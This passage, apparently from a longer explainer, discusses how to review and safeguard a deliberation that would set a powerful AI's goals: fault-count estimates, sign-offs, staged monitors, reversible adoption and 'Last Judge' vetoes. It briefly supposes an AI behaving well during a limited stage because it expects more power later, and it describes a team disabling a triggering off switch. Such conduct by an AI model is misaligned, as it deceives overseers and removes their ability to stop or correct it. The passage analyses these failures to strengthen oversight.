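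Most of the estimates were too low. With two or three readers, no version met the researchers' standard of a typical error below 20% and no wildly wrong estimates. The best version for three readers typically fell 27% short, and another once gave an estimate fifteen times the true number of faults. With four or more readers, the best versions were those that allow for some faults being harder to find than others. Their typical error was 5% to 16%, according to an earlier report on the same data, Briand, El Emam and colleagues' *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997).

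Correcting the estimates afterward is difficult. If past estimates averaged half the true number, doubling the next one corrects the average but also doubles the scatter. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, got better results by sorting the faults into groups first, but their readers were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes. Planted faults may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, consider it essential to test the method on naturally occurring faults before relying on it in real projects.

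A rough estimate might still be good enough for deciding whether to continue. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated 1,000 inspections under each of 48 sets of conditions, with two readers looking for 30 faults. In one version of the test, the document needed another inspection if the pair had found less than 57% of the faults. In 39 of the 48 conditions, the best estimator led to the right decision more often than never reinspecting would have. But it was right at least 70% of the time in only eight conditions, and in those eight the readers were so good that never reinspecting would have worked as well or better.

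The convener could also ask each reviewer to write down privately what share of the faults they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' guesses had a median error of zero, but warn that relying on guesses alone makes the decision less transparent. Those inspectors had reviewed many similar documents, while nobody has comparable experience with deliberation specifications.

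### Why the estimate is usually too low

The calculation assumes that a fault one team finds is no easier for the other team to find than any other fault. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose a text contains 40 faults. The first team finds 60% of the 20 ordinary ones, and the second finds 50%. Neither team can see the other 20, perhaps because every reviewer learned the same theory of voting. The teams then report 12 and 10 faults with 6 in common, as before. The estimate is still 20, so the convener thinks that four faults remain when there are 24.

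The estimate is also too low when some faults are simply harder for both teams to find. Suppose there are 30 faults, half easy to find and half hard, and each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each team reports 15 faults, with about 10 in common, so the estimated total is 22. Together the teams have found about 20, so the estimate implies that about two are missing when the actual number is about ten.

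Rival auditors can cause the opposite error. Suppose there are 20 faults, ten favouring party A and ten favouring party B, and each party's team finds 80% of the faults that hurt it but only 20% of those that help it. Each team reports 10 faults, with an average of 3.2 in common, so the estimate is 10 × 10 / 3.2, or about 31. El-Emam and Laitenberger advise against pairing readers who look for different faults. A convener who wants auditors from competing parties can instead put people from every party on both teams, or make a separate estimate for each direction of bias. Here, each separate estimate is 8 × 2 / 1.6 = 10, which is correct.

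If both teams use the same AI model to draft findings, the overlap in their findings may mostly reflect what that model detects. The estimate will then be too low, as it is when reviewers have the same training.

No version of the method covers faults that only appear during a run. If the order of two reports shifts the result by 15 points and the text gives no sign of it, neither team can find the shift, so it adds nothing to n₁, n₂ or m. The estimate of remaining faults can therefore be zero even when the result is very sensitive to order.

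A convener should therefore treat a high estimate as a good reason to continue, but should not stop just because the estimate is low, partly because the count gives a trivial fault the same weight as a fatal one. Before stopping, the convener could check that the planned trial runs are complete and that a few reviewers who have never seen the text find no new serious mechanism.

Repeating the whole cycle gives a flawed specification more chances to pass. Arbital warns that if a project needs a dozen attempts to define CEV, the version that finally passes will probably be the first one whose remaining flaws are all hidden. If every version is seriously flawed and the review passes such versions 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of twelve gets through is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

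### What an honest sign-off can claim

A sign-off is the statement that reviewers publish when they stop. It can't honestly say that the specification is unbiased, but it can say what the reviewers tested and what happened. An invented example might include the following entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Text | Version 7, with its code and definitions; any later change cancels the sign-off |
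| Standard | Reading order may move the outcome by at most 5 points |
| Reviewers | Two mixed teams of six, with each member's party, employer and source of pay |
| Findings that stood | 16, of which the drafter repaired 14 and accepted two as judgment calls |
| Findings rejected | Nine, each with the adjudicator's reason and any reply |
| Trial result | A shift of 2 points, with a margin of error of 7, so the trial did not confirm the 5-point limit |
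| Not tested | Runs longer than ten days, participants with enhanced abilities, the AI's own predictions |

Later reviewers can use the reasons for rejecting findings to decide which ones to reopen. For example, suppose the adjudicator rejected a finding about a late deadline because the specification lasts only a week. If the drafter extends the specification to a year, somebody should look at the finding again.

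The sign-off should also state how many earlier versions the drafter tried and how many the reviewers rejected. Reviewers who disagree with the majority should be able to publish their reasons in the same document. Otherwise the convener may spend weeks negotiating wording that everyone can sign but that tells readers little.

A vague sign-off could leave people less safe than no sign-off. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a forum post about a different safeguard, illustrates false security with a driver who thinks a seatbelt protects against every effect of a crash. That driver would be better off without the seatbelt. Similarly, a government that reads "reviewed by twelve experts" might skip precautions it would otherwise have taken, even though the experts had never tested a run longer than ten days.

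### Safeguards during the full run

Nobody has tried the following safeguards on a deliberation that sets a powerful AI's goal, so the case for them rests on argument.

The convener can divide the full run into stages and have monitors check agreed signs after each one. They might check whether the participants are still working on the original question, whether a few people do all the talking, and whether the group has changed its own voting rule. The AI can apply a similar check itself. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a young AI that finds people's extrapolated wishes too unpredictable or contradictory leaves the question open and calls a programmer instead of guessing, or it suspends itself or shuts down, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely.

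Monitors should be able to stop the run but not advise the participants. Yudkowsky sets the same limit for programmers, who may not adjust CEV once it is running but may halt it at any time before the final decision. If monitors can also restart the run, however, they can influence its conclusion by rejecting results they dislike. Suppose they prefer conclusion A, which each run reaches 30% of the time. If they can reject two results and start again each time, the chance of A rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

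If the AI predicts the deliberation instead of carrying it out, there may be no stages to inspect. Reviewers can ask it to predict what participants would conclude after one, three and ten days, then compare the answers with trials of those lengths. This would catch a bad predictor early, but accurate short-term predictions would be weak evidence of accuracy in the deliberation's second century.

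The convener could ask three groups to write specifications without seeing one another's drafts, and have the AI act only where all three specifications lead to the same conclusion. As with auditors, this helps much less if the groups make the same mistakes. If each specification has an independent 10% chance of approving a particular disaster, all three will approve it one time in a thousand. A 4% chance of a shared mistake that leads all three to approve it would raise that risk to at least 4%.

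Requiring agreement also favours the status quo. If each specification has an independent 80% chance of approving a useful change, all three approve it only 51% of the time. The convener has to announce the rule for disagreements before seeing any conclusions, because someone who can choose among three results afterward has the kind of influence that Yudkowsky calls gerrymandering. Even if the AI does nothing when the specifications disagree, the disagreement is some evidence that the starting point of the deliberation affects its conclusions.

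**Reversible adoption.** The AI could first publish the conclusion as advice, then act on it in ways people can undo, and only later make permanent changes. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to the choice of a starting procedure. He prefers to start with one for humanity as a whole, because it can later give each individual a separate process. If the designers start with separate processes, nobody can rewrite the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules is permanent. Arbital adds that people should not attempt CEV with their first advanced AI, and should begin with one that performs limited tasks.

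Some conclusions can't be acted on reversibly. For example, an AI that creates a billion new conscious minds can't undo this without killing them. Other changes start out reversible but become harder to undo as people come to rely on them. An AI might also behave well during a limited stage because it expects more power afterward. Waiting also favors those who benefit from the present situation.

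### The Last Judge

The most direct safeguard is to have someone look at the conclusion and reject it if it is terrible. Yudkowsky considers letting the programmers do this before they set the AI irrevocably in motion. They could instead appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. In 2004, he was not sure a judge would be necessary and thought one would be difficult to set up safely.

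Limiting the judge to one bit keeps the programmers from learning how to adjust the definition to their taste. Arbital suggests that the programmers should receive no other information after a rejection, and gives the example of a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. It also warns that the judge might see something in the simulated future that damages their mind.

A good conclusion may also look terrible. Yudkowsky asks what Americans in 1800 would have thought of America in 2000. Abolitionists would have welcomed the end of slavery, but he thinks most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He is certain that even a good future would contain something that would horrify people today. Arbital makes the same point with ancient Greeks who inspect the output of their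 own CEV and find no glorious deaths in combat. But if the Greeks refuse on principle to look, an unforeseen fault might turn their world into paperclips.

An invented example shows what each choice costs. Suppose 10% of conclusions are faulty, and a judge is shocked by 90% of the faulty ones and 40% of the sound ones. The judge rejects whatever is shocking. Out of 100 conclusions, the judge rejects 9 faulty and 36 sound ones, so four out of five rejections are mistakes. What happens next depends on the rule:

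| Rule | Faulty conclusion takes effect | Sound but shocking conclusion takes effect | Nothing takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 10% | 36% | 0% |
| Rejection shuts the project down | 1% | 0% | 45% |
| One rejection, then a second run that stands | 5.5% | 16.2% | 0% |
| New runs until the judge accepts | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |

The last rule looks safe and always produces a result, but never one that shocks the judge, so the deliberation might as well have stopped at the judge's present opinions. Shutting the project down has the lowest risk of a faulty conclusion. Although most shutdowns would be mistakes, shutting down may be the right choice if people can try again later and a faulty conclusion would be permanent.

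The last two rows assume that each new run is independent. If the fault is in the text, the next run will probably have it too. A judge with a single veto could reject the faulty conclusion once but could not block it the second time. A second run makes sense only after someone has found and repaired the cause, which requires more than one bit of information.

### Criteria, blind judges and a single veto

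The parties can reduce the judge's discretion by using their agreed list of unacceptable conclusions as fixed criteria and having the judge ignore any other surprising conclusion. This works best with a short list of extreme outcomes. Yudkowsky expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he suggests that a later humanity might abandon private property. In 1800, a list that ruled out interracial marriage could have had wide support. With fixed criteria, the veto still reflects present opinion, but the parties have to state that opinion publicly before anyone knows which conclusion it will block.

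The judge also has to interpret the criteria. Yudkowsky imagines a society that moves infants into private universes because its philosophy forbids interfering with them. The parents are in tears, and the society's philosophers offer learned justifications. A criterion against "harm to children" doesn't settle whether this is a crime or moral progress. He doesn't expect that he would answer ten such questions correctly himself.

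The judges could instead see the process but not the conclusion. They could check that the participants received the specified readings, that nobody threatened them, and that the program matched the text. A judge who doesn't know which side won can't reject the result for being unwelcome. But the conclusion is hard to conceal, since anyone who reads a long argument about animal welfare can probably guess where it is heading. The judges may also approve an orderly-looking process that ends in disaster. Jang and colleagues' simulated discussions looked like real deliberation even though most of the changes of mind had little to do with the other speakers. And if viewing the inside of a simulated deliberation can damage people, a concern raised on Arbital, process judges would be more exposed than someone who sees only the conclusion.

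The two kinds of judge could work in sequence, with one group certifying the process without knowing the result and another person checking the conclusion against the short list. A shocking conclusion that is not on the list would stand if the process was sound. This is probably the best available compromise, though it fails if a disastrous conclusion is missing from the list and the process showed no sign of trouble.

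A single-use veto keeps the judge from rejecting one result after another, but it may leave the second run without protection. In the table, a second run whose result must stand raises the risk of a faulty conclusion from 1% to 5.5%. The judge might also hesitate to use the veto in the first run, to save it for something worse. It is safer if the veto ends the project, as an off switch does, and any new attempt begins with a new review.

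Even this rule works only if people follow it. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a sensible team whose off switch keeps triggering. The team believes a rival is about to launch a worse AI, decides the switch is probably malfunctioning, and disables it. Yudkowsky wrote that stopping before the final step leaves humanity no worse off than before, but a team in a race may not believe this.

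### Who reviews the holders of the veto

A drafter who can't change the reading list may still be able to influence the outcome by appointing a judge who will reject every conclusion but one. The auditors should therefore examine the appointment as they would any other clause, and each party could have the right to strike out a few candidates. The convener could then draw the judge at random from those who remain, late enough that nobody has time to bribe or threaten the person chosen.

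Using a panel brings back the problem of voting rules. Suppose nine judges each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound conclusion, independently of one another. If any one judge can stop the project, the panel will wrongly stop it 87% of the time when the conclusion is sound. If stopping it takes five votes, that falls to 2%, but the panel will also let more faulty conclusions through. Neither rule is neutral, so the parties have to choose one before the run.

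A real person may not understand a conclusion that took enhanced deliberators centuries to reach, and may have to rely on a summary that the AI wrote. One answer is to use a predicted judge, who would know and understand more. Arbital describes an elaborate version, intended for a case in which 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would accept a world where people may create artificial beings and hurt them:

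1. The AI extrapolates what everyone on Earth would want.
2. It separately extrapolates what the project's contributors would want, weighted by contribution, and allows them only to approve or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, the AI repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote again.
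4. If they reject this too, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors have to judge whether each result is too horrible to allow. The AI removes from their reasoning any thought that the next option might suit them better. It also removes any worry about this check from the people it extrapolates, who could otherwise change their conclusions to pass it. A reviewer should file findings against both edits, since they change the people whose wishes the AI is supposed to follow. The scheme also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. Arbital defends this by arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built.

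*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* explains how a predicted judge could fail. A team tries to extrapolate a man called Steve and give the result a veto, but the team has misunderstood what kind of thing a human mind is. The extrapolated mind fully understands the mistake, but it also knows that it doesn't really come from a human. It feels it has no right to interfere with a human project, so it approves the launch. Steve can't object because he doesn't see the fault, and the AI has no reason to object because the faulty definitions are its goal.

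The post also warns about requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the method that produced it. If the judge and the deliberation depend on the same mistaken assumption, a judge who noticed the mistake would disapprove of the method, so the requirement would select judges who don't notice it. The convener should therefore avoid using the same method, programmers or AI model for both the judge and the deliberation.

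Reviewers can at least partly test a human judge beforehand. They could give candidates descriptions of invented societies, some with a planted disaster and others strange but harmless, and record how often each candidate rejects each kind. This would provide rough values for the 90% and 40% in the earlier example and show which candidates reject everything unfamiliar. With the sign-off, the convener should publish the test results, who chose the judge, and what happens after a rejection.
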